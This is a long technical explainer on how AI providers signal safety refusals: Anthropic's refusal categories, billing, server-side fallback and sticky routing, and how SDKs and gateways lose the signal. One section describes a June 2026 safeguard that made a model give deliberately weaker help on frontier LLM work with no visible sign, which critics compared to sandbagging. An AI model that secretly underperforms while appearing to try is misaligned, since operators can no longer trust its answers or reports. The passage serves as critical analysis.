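If a classifier declines a request before the model has written anything, the response has HTTP status 200 and no content. This is Anthropic's sample, shortened and reordered:

```
"model": "claude-fable-5",
"stop_reason": "refusal",
"content": [],
"usage": {"output_tokens": 0, "input_tokens": 412},
"stop_details": {
  "explanation": "This request was declined because it could enable cyber harm.",
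  "category": "cyber", "type": "refusal"}
```

The explanation is for people to read, and its wording can change. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) shows a different sentence for the same category. An app can display the explanation but should base its decisions on `stop_reason`.

Developers can't reliably detect a refusal by checking for empty content. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* describes empty responses with the stop reason `end_turn`, which usually occur because Claude treats its turn as complete after a tool result.

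There are five named categories:

| Category | What the request could involve | Does Anthropic charge if there was no output? |
|---|---|---|
| `cyber` | Malware, exploits or other cyber harm | No |
| `bio` | Biological harm, such as dangerous lab methods | Yes |
| `frontier_llm` | Help with developing competing AI models | Yes |
| `reasoning_extraction` | Getting the model to write out its internal reasoning | Yes |
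| `general_harms` | Other areas of Anthropic's usage policy | No |

For every category except `reasoning_extraction`, Anthropic warns that harmless work can trigger a refusal. But an operator can easily trigger that one by accident too. Many developers ask a model to fill in a "reasoning" field before its answer, or to think in a scratchpad section, and either instruction can lead to a refusal. The instruction may be in the system prompt or a tool description, so the model can refuse even when the end user's question is innocent. Anthropic has no fallback model to suggest for this category, so it recommends changing the prompt. The operator can still ask for a short explanation of the answer, or use a separate setting to request a summary of the model's thinking.

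Some refusals have a null category because they fit none of the five, and it is unclear whether any of these come from the model itself. Bricken and colleagues wrote in June that a model's own refusals also have the stop reason `refusal`, but Anthropic's current streaming guide lists them as ordinary text. According to the guide, Anthropic is still bringing its different kinds of refusal together under this stop reason. A null category therefore doesn't establish that a classifier was responsible.

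If a prompt fails Anthropic's input or copyright validation, the API returns a 400 error instead of a stop reason.

### Which refusals cost money

On 2 June 2026, Anthropic stopped charging for refusals that produce no output. On 24 September, it resumed charging for these refusals in the `bio`, `frontier_llm` and `reasoning_extraction` categories. If a refusal comes partway through an answer, the operator pays for the input and the output generated so far, whatever the category.

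Anthropic gives two reasons for the September change. Charging is meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards, since someone who sends thousands of variations of a forbidden prompt now pays for each one. Anthropic also measures few false positives in these categories, so fewer honest customers should have to pay for its mistakes.

The second reason is hard to check. A low volume of false positives could mean that the classifier is accurate or that few customers do this kind of work. Anthropic makes the stronger claim in its help centre that false positive rates are lowest in these areas, but its billing rules include no figures for volume or rate. A biology company whose harmless requests often trigger the classifier would pay for many of them even if such mistakes are rare overall.

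The charge for a refusal can be noticeable in long conversations. Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens, so a request with 500,000 uncached input tokens would cost $4 and return nothing if refused as `bio`, but would be free if refused as `cyber`. `usage` would show 500,000 input tokens in both cases, so an operator who wants to predict the bill also has to record the category. Free refusals still count towards the operator's rate limits.

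### Fallback, step by step

Instead of accepting a refusal, an operator can ask the API to try another model within the same call. Anthropic calls this server-side fallback, and the operator turns it on for each request:

```
header:  anthropic-beta: server-side-fallback-2026-07-01
body:    "model": "claude-fable-5", "fallbacks": "default", ...
```

The request then goes through these steps:

1. Claude Fable 5's classifiers check the request, and keep checking while the model writes.
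2. If a classifier declines, the API looks up the model that Anthropic recommends for that category. If there isn't one, the operator gets the refusal.
3. The API runs the request on the recommended model.
4. The operator gets a single response, which names the model that answered.

In place of `"default"`, the operator can list up to three models, which the API tries in order. Anthropic's sample response comes from a request that listed Claude Opus 4.8. Shortened and reordered, it reads:

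```
"model": "claude-opus-4-8",
"stop_reason": "end_turn",
"stop_details": null,
"content": [
  {"type": "fallback",
   "trigger": {"type": "refusal", "category": "cyber"},
   "from": {"model": "claude-fable-5"},
   "to": {"model": "claude-opus-4-8"}},
  {"type": "text", ...}],
"usage": {"input_tokens": 412, "output_tokens": 264,
  "iterations": [
    {"type": "message", "model": "claude-fable-5",
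     "output_tokens": 0, "input_tokens": 535},
    {"type": "fallback_message", "model": "claude-opus-4-8",
     "output_tokens": 264, "input_tokens": 412}]}
```

The `model` field names the model that answered. The `fallback` block shows where one model took over from another, and why. `usage.iterations` lists every attempt with its own token counts.

When a fallback succeeds, the final answer is not a refusal, so `stop_details` is null and the category appears only in `trigger`. Anthropic's documentation from June 2026 has no `trigger` field. At that time, an operator whose fallback succeeded could see that Fable 5 had declined but could not see the category.

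The token counts at the top of `usage` cover only the final attempt, so cost reports should use `iterations`. In this sample, the declined attempt was free because the category was `cyber`. If it had been `bio`, the operator would also have paid for the 535 tokens in the first `iterations` entry, at Fable 5's price.

A `fallback_message` entry shows that a fallback model ran, but not that it gave an answer. If every model in the list declines, the last attempt still appears as `fallback_message`, and the stop reason is `refusal`. An app has to check both fields before it records a successful fallback.

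Only a classifier's decision triggers fallback. If the first model is overloaded or has reached its rate limit, the operator gets the usual error. If the fallback model is unavailable, the operator gets the original refusal, and `stop_details.recommended_model` may name a model to try directly. End users can therefore see more refusals during busy periods, even though the classifiers are no stricter.

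### Choosing the fallback model

With the default setting, the operator does not have to maintain a list of fallback models, but Anthropic does not publish the routing for each model and may change its recommendations. An operator can learn which model handles a given category only by reading responses. A company that has to test every model before customers use it should name its fallback models instead.

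The choice is limited. According to Anthropic's *Fallback credit*, these are the permitted targets:

| Model that declines | Permitted fallback models |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Opus 5, Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |

Anyone who measures a model's performance also needs to know which model answered. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, even professional testers could not readily tell whether they were getting Claude Fable 5 or a lesser model. A chart in the article shows a 100% fallback rate on one benchmark, ProgramBench. If every task falls back to Opus 4.8, the score is for Opus 4.8, even if the tester labels it Fable 5. Bricken and colleagues recommend basing such statistics on `usage.iterations` rather than on the model named in the request.

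### Declines before and during the answer

What the operator sees depends on when the classifier declines and whether the app is streaming. Anthropic documents four cases:

| | Streaming | Not streaming |
|---|---|---|
| **Before any output** | The opening event names the fallback model. The `fallback` block comes first, then the answer. | The `fallback` block comes first, then the answer. |
| **During the answer** | The partial text stays. A `fallback` block follows it, and the fallback model continues from there. | The partial text is missing. The `fallback` block comes first, and the fallback model answers without having seen that text. |

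When a streamed request falls back before any output, the end user waits longer because the stream can't open until the second model starts. Unlike OpenAI's unexplained delays, this one has a visible cause in the `fallback` block. The cause was not always visible. On the day Fable 5 came out, Bricken and colleagues described this retry as "invisible", with no fallback event in the stream. Software built from those instructions may not expect the block.

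When the requested model declines in the middle of a stream, the opening event has already named that model, and the API can't correct the event. Software that reads the model name has to get the fallback model's name from the `fallback` block or from `usage.iterations` at the end of the stream.

Anthropic tells operators to discard the partial text when there is no fallback. With fallback, that text is the first part of the finished answer, so an app that deleted it would show the end user an answer with no beginning.

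Without streaming, a decline during the answer looks almost the same as one before it. The only difference is in the first model's token count, as in this hypothetical case:

```
"iterations": [
  {"type": "message", "model": "claude-fable-5",
   "input_tokens": 535, "output_tokens": 180},
  {"type": "fallback_message", "model": "claude-opus-4-8",
   "input_tokens": 412, "output_tokens": 264}]
```

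Fable 5 wrote 180 tokens before the classifier stopped it. The operator never receives that text but still pays for it.

### Sticky routing

After a conversation falls back once, Anthropic keeps a record for about an hour of which model answered. During that time, later requests in the conversation go straight to that model if they include `fallbacks`. This *sticky routing* avoids rerunning a model that would probably decline again because the refused message is still in the history.

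No model declines on these later turns, so there is no `fallback` block. A hypothetical response would contain:

```
"model": "claude-opus-4-8",
"content": [{"type": "text", "text": "..."}],
"stop_reason": "end_turn",
"usage": {"iterations": [
  {"type": "fallback_message", "model": "claude-opus-4-8", ...}]}
```

An app that looks only for `fallback` blocks would count one fallback in a conversation that had twenty. The only signs of the later fallbacks are the model name, the `fallback_message` entry, and the lack of an entry for the requested model, none of which includes the reason. To explain those fallbacks, the operator has to save the category from the turn that first fell back.

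Sticky routing also means that one false positive can affect a whole conversation. If the classifier wrongly flags the first question, a less capable model may answer the next ten, even if they are about something else. In June 2026, Anthropic applied sticky routing only to non-streaming requests. It now applies it to streaming requests too, but does not guarantee it, so the requested model may run again at any point.

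### Batches and agents

In a batch, an operator submits many requests together and collects the results later. A refused item has the result type `succeeded`, because the API processed it without an error:

```
"result": {"type": "succeeded",
  "message": {"stop_reason": "refusal", ...}}
```

Anthropic does not offer server-side fallback for batches, and a batch item that includes `fallbacks` has the result type `errored`. A refused item counts as a success, so the operator has to pick the refusals out of the successful results and send them to another model.

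Apps that use several agents need to enable fallback on every call, because the setting does not carry over when one agent starts another from inside a tool. Bricken and colleagues note that if one agent falls back, the others stay on the original model, so one finished report may contain work from two models.

Claude Managed Agents, a service in which Anthropic runs the agent for the operator, reports refusals differently. The session goes idle after a refused turn. Anthropic warns that the turn's stop reason can be `end_turn` and its `stop_details` can be null. Operators should check both fields and treat the turn as refused if either one has the type `refusal`.

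### Retrying from the operator's own software

Server-side fallback is available on Anthropic's own API and on one of its two Google Cloud services. Elsewhere, and for Claude Haiku 5.5 on every platform, the operator's software must retry refused requests. Anthropic's client libraries include a component that sends a refused request to each model on the operator's list in turn, adds the same `fallback` blocks that the server would, and keeps later turns on the model that accepted. If every model refuses, the app gets the last refusal.

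Operators can also write the retry themselves, but switching models in a long conversation can be expensive. Anthropic lets operators cache the start of a conversation so that they pay less to send it again. Each model has its own cache, so the fallback model has to store the conversation from scratch. Bricken and colleagues report that writing to the cache costs at least 1.25 times the normal input price, and reading from it costs a tenth. Opus 4.8 costs $5 per million input tokens, so writing a 200,000-token conversation to its cache costs at least $1.25, while reading it costs $0.10.

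*Fallback credit* removes the difference. If the operator has turned it on with a beta header, a refusal can contain two more fields (the token here is made up):

```
"stop_details": {"type": "refusal", "category": "cyber",
  "fallback_credit_token": "abc123...",
  "fallback_has_prefill_claim": true}
```

The operator sends the token with the retry, and Anthropic charges as though the conversation had used the second model from the start. When `fallback_has_prefill_claim` is true, the operator can also send back the partial answer for the second model to continue.

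The token expires after five minutes, and the prompt, tools and most other settings must match the refused request exactly. A different beta header can also cause an error, and because the error message refers to the request *body*, a developer may look for the fault in the wrong place. AWS uses a different date in the header's name than Anthropic does, so operators on Bedrock should use AWS's version. Refusals from Claude Haiku 5.5 and refusals in batches carry no credit.

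### The malware question on Anthropic's API

Suppose the security-training company uses Claude Fable 5.1 with streaming, and has named Opus 4.8 as its fallback. The trainee asks how the malware sample spreads. Fable 5.1 starts to answer, a classifier mistakes the explanation for help with an attack, and Opus 4.8 takes over. The content of the finished hypothetical response would be:

```
{"type": "text", "text": "This worm spreads by scanning the local"},
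{"type": "fallback",
 "from": {"model": "claude-fable-5-1"},
 "to": {"model": "claude-opus-4-8"},
 "trigger": {"type": "refusal", "category": "cyber"}},
{"type": "text", "text": " network for unpatched machines. ..."}
```

Without fallback, the stream would stop after "local", with the stop reason `refusal` and the category `cyber`. The five questions have these answers:

| Question | Without fallback | With fallback |
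|---|---|---|
| Did something intervene? | Yes; the stop reason is `refusal` | Yes; there is a `fallback` block, though the stop reason is `end_turn` |
| At which stage? | After the answer had started, though the question may have been the cause | The same |
| Under which rule? | The `cyber` category; the response does not identify the words that triggered it | The same, from `trigger` |
| What happened to the content? | The classifier cut it off, and the app should remove the partial text | The trainee got a full answer, written by two models |
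| Whose setting was it? | Anthropic's | Anthropic's classifier, and the company's choice of fallback |

Fallback gives the trainee an answer but also makes the false positive easier to overlook. The company should log the category each time, because a rising number of `cyber` fallbacks would mean that its trainees are mostly using Opus 4.8 while the app requests Fable 5.1. Sticky routing will probably send the trainee's next question to Opus 4.8 too, but starting a new conversation for each topic would limit this.

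Opus 4.8 might itself decline or leave out the technical detail. If the model softens the answer because of its training, the response will look like any other successful fallback.

The company could also apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. Anthropic offers Claude Mythos 5.2, which has the same capabilities as Fable 5.2, only to organisations it has verified through programmes like this one. Because access is restricted, Mythos would probably refuse fewer security questions.

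A company that sells its app to other businesses can use user profiles to tell Anthropic which customer each request is for. Anthropic introduced these profiles in October 2026 so that it can restrict one customer without cutting off the whole company. Each profile has an `enforcement_status` field, which the company can check when a customer's requests start to fail.

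## Claude Fable 5 in June 2026: a safeguard designed to leave no signal

The `frontier_llm` refusals on Anthropic's API replaced a safeguard that Anthropic had designed to give no signal in the response. For probably only a few days in June 2026, Claude Fable 5 could give deliberately weaker help with building advanced language models without any sign to the operator or the end user.

### 9 June: the announcement

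Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. It said in its launch post that classifiers would pass requests in three areas to Claude Opus 4.8: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training one model on another's outputs). Anthropic promised to tell users whenever this happened.

A fourth area appeared only in the system card, the document in which Anthropic reports its safety tests. On page 13 of 319, Anthropic wrote that it would limit Fable 5's effectiveness on requests aimed at "frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most capable large language models. Its examples were pipelines for pretraining (the first and largest stage of training), systems for training across many machines, and the design of machine-learning chips. Anthropic wrote that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user" and that Fable 5 would not fall back to another model.

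Anthropic worried about speeding up other developers, who might build equally risky systems without matching safeguards, though it was unsure how severe this risk was. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models. A technical limit would also hold back companies that ignored the terms.

The published card no longer contains the original passage, but it survives in quotations. Willison (2026) copied the central part on 10 June in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. A forum essay, *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026), reproduces all three paragraphs. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert quotes an excerpt in his Interconnects newsletter post *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. All three copies match where they overlap.

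Anthropic estimated that the safeguards would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The effect on those organisations could have been large. If they accounted for all the affected traffic and each sent an average amount, the safeguards would have affected at least 30% of their requests (0.03 divided by 0.1). AI developers probably send far more than average, so the real share was likely lower. The estimate also doesn't separate correct matches from false positives.

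### Three ways to weaken an answer

Anthropic named three methods but introduced them with "such as", so the list may be incomplete. Anthropic did not say which of them Fable 5 used.

**Prompt modification** is the hidden rewording described earlier. The provider could weaken an answer by adding a line such as "keep the answer general" to the operator's prompt.

**Steering vectors** change the model's internal calculations while it runs. At each layer, a language model represents the text as long lists of numbers, called activations. Researchers can record the activations for examples that show some trait and for examples that don't, then subtract one average from the other. The result is a vector, *v*, that points roughly in the direction of the trait. To steer the model, the provider adds a multiple of this vector to the activations, *h*, at one or more layers:

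```
new h = h + (strength × v)
```

A positive strength pushes the answer towards the trait, and a negative one pushes it away. The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, don't change.

**Parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT)** trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. In one common version, low-rank adaptation, the provider adds the product of two thin matrices to a large one. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million numbers, but a rank-8 add-on needs only 65,536, about 0.4% as many. This is small enough for a provider to keep an add-on ready and apply it only to requests that a classifier has flagged.

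None of these methods would have changed the fields that operators normally check. A weakened answer can end as naturally as a good one, so its finish reason would look normal. The `model` field names the model but doesn't show whether the provider has steered it or attached an add-on. OpenAI's rerouting of Codex in February 2026 was detectable because a different model answered, but here the same model would have answered less well.

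The security trainee's malware question would have come under the visible cyber safeguard. But suppose the training company is also building a small model to grade trainees' written work. Its developer asks Fable 5 why training slows down after adding a second server. This is far from frontier development, but it does concern training across several machines, and a classifier could mistake it for the real target. The hypothetical response would be:

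```
"model": "claude-fable-5",
"stop_reason": "end_turn",
"stop_details": null,
"content": [{"type": "text", "text": "Check the network connection between..."}]
```

An unrestricted answer would have the same values in every field except the text. This is how the operator could answer the five questions under the original safeguard and under the visible one that replaced it:

| Question | Silent safeguard | Visible refusal, without fallback |
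|---|---|---|
| Did something intervene? | Unknown | Yes; the stop reason is `refusal` |
| At which stage? | Unknown | Before the answer if there was no output, otherwise during it |
| Under which rule? | Unknown | The `frontier_llm` category, though not the words that triggered it |
| What happened to the content? | The developer got weaker advice and may have followed it | Anthropic declined the request or cut off the answer |
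| Whose setting was it? | Anthropic's, but nothing in the response points to it | Anthropic's |

The company might buy a faster network connection because of the weaker advice. If the model had refused to answer, the developer could have asked another model straight away.

Runtime changes can also do unintended damage. Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026) reports that early prototypes of the safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures and signs of apparent distress in the model. Anthropic found no increase in apparent distress with the version it launched, but that doesn't show how well the model answered harmless questions.

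### 10 and 11 June: criticism and reversal

Criticism began within hours of the release, Goldman (2026) reported in *Fortune*, in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. It came from open-source researchers and from AI safety experts who usually side with Anthropic. Lambert called the restriction "appalling". Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, objected that it would hold back the AI side of research on cancer and Alzheimer's disease.

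Anthropic announced a change late on Wednesday 10 June, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's apology to *WIRED*, "We made the wrong tradeoff", and a fuller statement from its developer account. From that week, flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as cyber and biology requests already did. The API would return a reason for the refusal, and Anthropic promised to extend this to server-side fallback within days.

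According to the card's changelog for 11 June, Anthropic rewrote the description of the safeguard, updated the section on model welfare, and deleted a footnote about the alignment of models running the earlier version. The footnote had been in a section on the risk that Claude might undermine research at other AI developers.

Fable 5 almost certainly ran with the silent safeguard at first, although some reports, including The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5*, say Anthropic had only planned it. The revised card refers to "the version of these safeguards we launched". A developer who used the model for training work that week can't tell from saved responses whether the safeguard weakened any of them.

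Anthropic's own apps now automatically send a flagged request to an Opus model and notify the user. On the API, Anthropic blocks the request unless the operator has set up fallback. An app that would have received a weaker answer on 9 June could therefore receive none after the change, although its operator would know why.

The reversal also left the restriction in place, and many critics had objected to that as much as to the secrecy. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic could still use its best model for frontier research while limiting everyone else. Willison welcomed the visible fallback but wanted Anthropic to drop the whole category. In a note added on 11 June, Lambert praised the quick change but wrote that it did not fully restore trust.

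### Should a safeguard be visible?

The argument for hiding a safeguard is that determined misusers could learn from a visible flag which attempts fail. Anthropic also said that it could target an invisible safeguard more narrowly, and that this let it release Fable 5 quickly and with very few false positives.

Only Anthropic could check that last claim. Users can't report a false positive they can't see, so a lack of complaints would be weak evidence that the safeguard is accurate. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* argues that complaints about earlier, visible filters had helped Anthropic make them more precise. With a silent safeguard, Anthropic would lose that information and much of the pressure to improve.

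The visible filters on Fable 5 show how such reports can arise. On 10 June, the writer at Understanding AI asked the model "What is protein?" and a filter downgraded the request to Opus 4.8. By the time the article came out, the same question got a normal answer. It isn't clear whether a user's complaint led to the fix, but anyone who saw the downgrade notice could have complained.

Because the safeguard gave no signal, researchers also had reason to doubt answers it hadn't affected. A poor answer from Fable 5 could have come from a vague prompt, an ordinary mistake or a deliberate limit, and a researcher would have had no simple way to tell which. The essay's author spoke to friends in AI safety research. Almost none of them could work out whether their projects would trigger the safeguard, and they were reluctant to use the model at all. A measure aimed at 0.03% of traffic could therefore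 deter many people it wasn't aimed at.

A silent safeguard would also make benchmark results harder to interpret. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 scored 84.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of coding tasks, compared with 88% for Mythos 5, which has the same weights but fewer safeguards. In 20.9% of Fable 5's trials, a safety refusal led to a fallback to Opus 4.8, so readers can see a likely reason for the lower score. If a silent safeguard had weakened those answers instead, an outside tester would probably have concluded that Fable 5 was worse at coding.

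A hidden safeguard can also expand without anyone outside the company noticing. The boundary of "frontier LLM development" was already unclear, since a method for training a leading model may also be useful for a small academic one. If Anthropic had later widened the classifier's scope, users might have noticed worse answers but blamed a general decline in the model. That explanation would have been plausible because, as Goldman reports, developers had complained earlier in 2026 that quiet changes to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, made it perform worse.

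Several critics asked why Anthropic hid this safeguard but left those for more dangerous subjects visible. If hiding a safeguard makes it stronger, there should be more reason to hide the ones for cyberattacks and biological weapons than the one for language-model training. Lambert saw the inconsistency as a sign that Anthropic was protecting its competitive position. A less damning explanation is that Anthropic had been running visible classifiers for some time but had not yet built one for model training that was robust enough to show users. Anthropic's statement that making visible safeguards robust takes time supports this explanation. Even so, the company switched to a visible version within days once it had accepted more false positives, so the delay it was avoiding may have been short.

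A spokesperson told Goldman that users might see more false positives while Anthropic refined the classifiers. A commenter on the forum essay soon described a probable false positive. The commenter had asked Fable 5 to check, and try to fix, some doubtful mathematics in a published machine-learning paper, and the request fell back to Opus 4.8. The work was of high quality, and the commenter would not have known about the switch without the notice.

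A narrower, silent safeguard might not have acted on this request. But the notice told the commenter which model had answered, and someone checking a proof might reasonably want a second opinion after learning that. More false positives with a stated reason are easier for operators to manage than fewer that look like ordinary bad answers, because operators can count the visible ones, retry them on another model and complain about them.

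### Forethought's proposal

Anthropic had already published a standard that seemed to rule out this kind of behaviour. Claude's Constitution, which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave, says Claude should either help as well as it can or make clear where it is falling short. It specifically says Claude should not *sandbag*, which means deliberately underperforming while appearing to try.

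*Notes on Inference Integrity*, by the research organisation Forethought, argues that the silent safeguard plausibly broke with this standard. The Constitution guides how Anthropic trains the model, but the safeguard acted later, at *inference time*, when the trained model was answering a request. A company could therefore train a model to be honest and then make it less honest whenever a classifier detected a sensitive subject.

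Forethought worries that hidden changes could be used for purposes well beyond protecting AI research. A company could apply one to a political group or even one person, then quickly withdraw it. A government could also press a company to alter certain answers, much as governments have pressed social media companies to hide or promote some kinds of speech. Forethought doesn't present evidence that any company has done this with a language model. It argues that the Fable 5 case shows the method is feasible and that outsiders would struggle to detect it.

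It proposes several measures:

- **A pledge.** AI companies would promise not to use undisclosed interventions that degrade or alter answers under certain conditions.
- **Prominent disclosure.** Companies would announce any conditional interventions clearly, instead of placing them in an obscure section of a model card.
- **Whistleblowing.** Employees could reasonably speak out if their company broke the pledge, as they could if it violated its published standards for the model.
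- **A "system spec".** Companies would apply their standards to the whole deployed system, including classifiers and runtime changes, as well as to the trained model.
- **Outside verification.** Third parties would eventually check that companies were keeping these promises.

Anthropic had disclosed the Fable 5 safeguard, so a pledge that covered only undisclosed interventions might have allowed it. The rule on prominence would have fit better, because the launch post omitted the safeguard and the system card described it in three paragraphs.

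Even with a prominent announcement, an operator would know only that Anthropic sometimes weakened responses, not whether it had weakened a particular one. To let operators identify weakened responses, the pledge would need to require a signal in each one, such as the refusal category that Anthropic now returns. Forethought describes the protection from voluntary pledges as rather weak, which is why it wants outside verification to follow.

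A system spec would be more useful to operators if it covered the API as well as the model's behaviour. It could state, for example, that the `model` field shows every change of model and that every classifier decision has a stop reason. Outside testers could then check those statements, although a hidden steering vector would still be much harder to find than a missing field.

### Later system cards

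Anthropic's later descriptions of its safeguards focus on what they block and how often they make mistakes. The *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, opens with a summary of the biology and cyber safeguards. The biology safeguards are the same as Fable 5's. Anthropic says the cyber safeguards produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch but will still block some harmless work. The summary and introduction contain no commitment to make every safeguard visible.

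Anthropic (2026) writes that Claude Opus 5.5 has broader biology safeguards than Opus 5, and that they also limit access to research that could serve good or harmful ends. The description doesn't cover whether users or operators will be able to tell when the safeguards act.

In its June statement, Anthropic told users that they "should have visibility" into its safeguards and the reasons for them, which is still the closest it has come to a commitment. The Decoder took this to mean that any protective measures would be visible from then on. But Anthropic's specific promise that users would see the fallback every time covered only Fable 5's safeguards for frontier language-model development. An operator using a newer model can rely on the refusal categories in Anthropic's documentation, but these describe how the API works now and do not rule out another silent safeguard.

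## How client libraries and gateways lose the signal

Even when a provider reports an intervention, the report may not reach the operator's code. Many apps read a provider's JSON through a software development kit (SDK), a library that turns each response into objects in the app's programming language. Some also use an agent framework, which runs a model and its tools in a loop, or a gateway, which translates several providers' APIs into one format.

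Developers write client libraries and gateways around the response fields they know about. When one of these layers has no place for a field, it usually drops the field without raising an error. If two providers use different codes for similar events, the layer may replace both with a single code.

### Azure annotations missing from go-openai

go-openai is an unofficial OpenAI library for the Go programming language that also works with Azure. Azure's annotations are additions to OpenAI's format, and until October 2024 the library had no fields for several of them.

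Suppose an operator ran Azure's prompt-attack detector in annotate mode and it matched a prompt:

```
Azure's response:  "prompt_filter_results": [{"content_filter_results":
                     {"jailbreak": {"detected": true, "filtered": false}}}]
Go object:         no such field
```

Go's standard JSON decoder ignores fields that a program hasn't defined, so the operator would have seen neither the match nor an error. The change *add jailbreak filter result, add ContentFilterResults on output* (juliomartinsdev, 2024) added fields for the prompt's annotations, each answer's annotations and the prompt-attack result. The library's maintainer merged it on 3 October 2024, a week after juliomartinsdev submitted it.

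The older version returned filter details when Azure rejected a prompt with a 400 error, but it had no field for the prompt-attack result. If the prompt-attack detector had blocked the security trainee's request for an encoded malware sample, the operator would probably have seen four harm categories rated "safe" and no reason given for the block.

Apps that still use an old version of the library have the same problem. An operator can test any library for it by comparing the fields in one saved raw response with those in the decoded object.

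### Bedrock traces missing from Strands telemetry

In 2026, a developer reported that, for streamed responses, the Strands Agents SDK left Bedrock's guardrail trace out of the telemetry records it exports to monitoring tools such as Datadog or Langfuse.

Bedrock does supply the trace. AWS's *ConverseStreamTrace* defines an optional guardrail object for streamed responses, and it arrives in the same `metadata` event as the token counts. The Strands function that processed this event extracted the usage figures but not the trace:

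```
"metadata": {
  "usage": {"inputTokens": 0, "outputTokens": 0, ...},   exported
  "trace": {"guardrail": {"inputAssessment": {...}}}}    dropped
```

The stop reason was less of a problem. Strands Agents' *strands.event_loop.event_loop* keeps `guardrail_intervened` separate from `content_filtered`, so the operator could still learn that a guardrail had acted, though not which policy had matched. Someone who had turned tracing on might have assumed the trace was empty.

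The fault matters more in detect mode, where the trace is the only sign of a match. A team previewing a new guardrail through its monitoring tool would have seen no matches and might then have turned on blocking, expecting few false positives.

It is unclear whether or when Strands fixed this. NewReleases' *github strands-agents/harness-sdk v1.36.0* lists three telemetry fixes, none of which mentions the guardrail trace. An operator on any version can deliberately trigger a guardrail and check whether the trace appears in the monitoring tool.

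The Strands Agents SDK has had a similar fault with tools. According to its *Changelog*, the SDK used to lose the original exception when a tool failed, so the telemetry marked every tool call as successful. Version 1.35.0, released on 8 April 2026, fixed this.

A framework can also cause a block. When an operator requested structured output, Strands added the instruction "You must format the previous response as structured output" to the conversation, which could trigger Bedrock's prompt-attack filter. Strands has since made the wording configurable. To diagnose this kind of false positive, operators need a log of the full request that the framework sent, because the end user's message doesn't contain the text that triggered the filter.

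### Gemini's codes in the Bifrost gateway

Bifrost is a gateway that can present Gemini's responses in OpenAI's format. OpenAI's format puts the finish reason inside an answer, but Gemini returns no answer when it blocks a prompt, so renaming the fields is not enough to convert the response.

Bifrost's developers had to add code to pass on Gemini's safety information. Before that, an app would probably have received an empty result with no reason. The correction covers blocked prompts and blocked answers, and gives both the same code:

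```
Gemini, prompt:  "promptFeedback": {"blockReason": "PROHIBITED_CONTENT"}
Gemini, answer:  "finishReason": "SAFETY"
Bifrost, both:   "finish_reason": "content_filter"
```

The app can now detect the block but cannot identify the stage from this code alone. A developer used to Azure could easily get this wrong, because on Azure the finish reason `content_filter` means the filter acted on the answer.

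The result also depends on which of OpenAI's two formats the app uses. These are the conversions documented in Bifrost's *Google Gemini*:

| Gemini's finish reason | Finish reason in Chat Completions format | Status in Responses format |
|---|---|---|
| `STOP` | `stop` | `completed` |
| `MAX_TOKENS` | `length` | `completed` |
| `SAFETY` | `content_filter` | `incomplete` |
| `SPII`, `PROHIBITED_CONTENT`, `RECITATION`, `BLOCKLIST`, `LANGUAGE`, `IMAGE_SAFETY` | `content_filter` | `completed` |
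| `MALFORMED_FUNCTION_CALL`, `UNEXPECTED_TOOL_CALL` | `tool_calls` | `completed` |

If the documentation matches the current code, the Responses format gives six kinds of block the same status as a finished answer. An answer that ran out of tokens also gets that status, although OpenAI's own API would mark it `incomplete`. In the Chat Completions format, a failed attempt to call a tool looks like an ordinary tool call.

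The table has no entry for `MODEL_ARMOR`, the code for Google's separate screening service. Operators who use that service should test what Bifrost returns for it.

### What a merged code hides

A single code is convenient because one check works for every provider, but the operator can no longer choose a response based on the cause.

Google Cloud doesn't let operators configure the filters behind `SPII` and `PROHIBITED_CONTENT`, but the two codes call for very different responses. After `SPII`, the app can remove personal details and try again. After `PROHIBITED_CONTENT`, which usually concerns child sexual abuse material, the operator may want a person to review the account. Once a client library or gateway has converted both codes to `content_filter`, the app has to handle them the same way, so it will either treat innocent users as suspects or miss serious cases. `LANGUAGE` is also converted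 to `content_filter`, though it apparently concerns the language of the text rather than harm.

Merging can also hide whose rule caused the block. Suppose the security-training company uses a gateway to switch between providers, and the gateway turns every block into `content_filter`. The trainee's malware question fails on each provider for a different reason:

- On Bedrock, the parent group's guardrail blocks it. The company should contact the group's administrators.
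- On Gemini, the company's own dangerous-content threshold is too strict. The company can loosen it.
- On Anthropic's API, a `cyber` classifier declines it. The company can retry on a fallback model.

With only the merged code, the company might loosen its Gemini threshold and wonder why the question still fails elsewhere. It also could not measure how many blocks came from its own settings.

A gateway can avoid most of this by returning the common code together with the original one. The second field name here is made up:

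```
"finish_reason": "content_filter",
"provider_finish_reason": "SPII"
```

The provider's original code lacks details such as Gemini's safety ratings or Anthropic's refusal category, so access to the full response is better. If a gateway offers neither the code nor the full response, the operator may need to call the provider directly to investigate a block.

### Blocks that count as successes

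Sometimes the signal arrives intact and the operator's software looks for it in the wrong place. A customer of Helicone, a service that logs calls to language models, was used to getting a 400 error when Azure filtered a request. Some filtered requests then began to appear as ordinary completions. The customer suspected Helicone, having made no changes to the Azure deployment. One of these responses, from May 2024, contained the following fields:

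```
"finish_reason": "content_filter",
"content_filter_results": {
  "sexual": {"filtered": true, "severity": "medium"}, ...},
"prompt_filter_results": [{"content_filter_results": {
  "sexual": {"filtered": false, "severity": "safe"}, ...}}],
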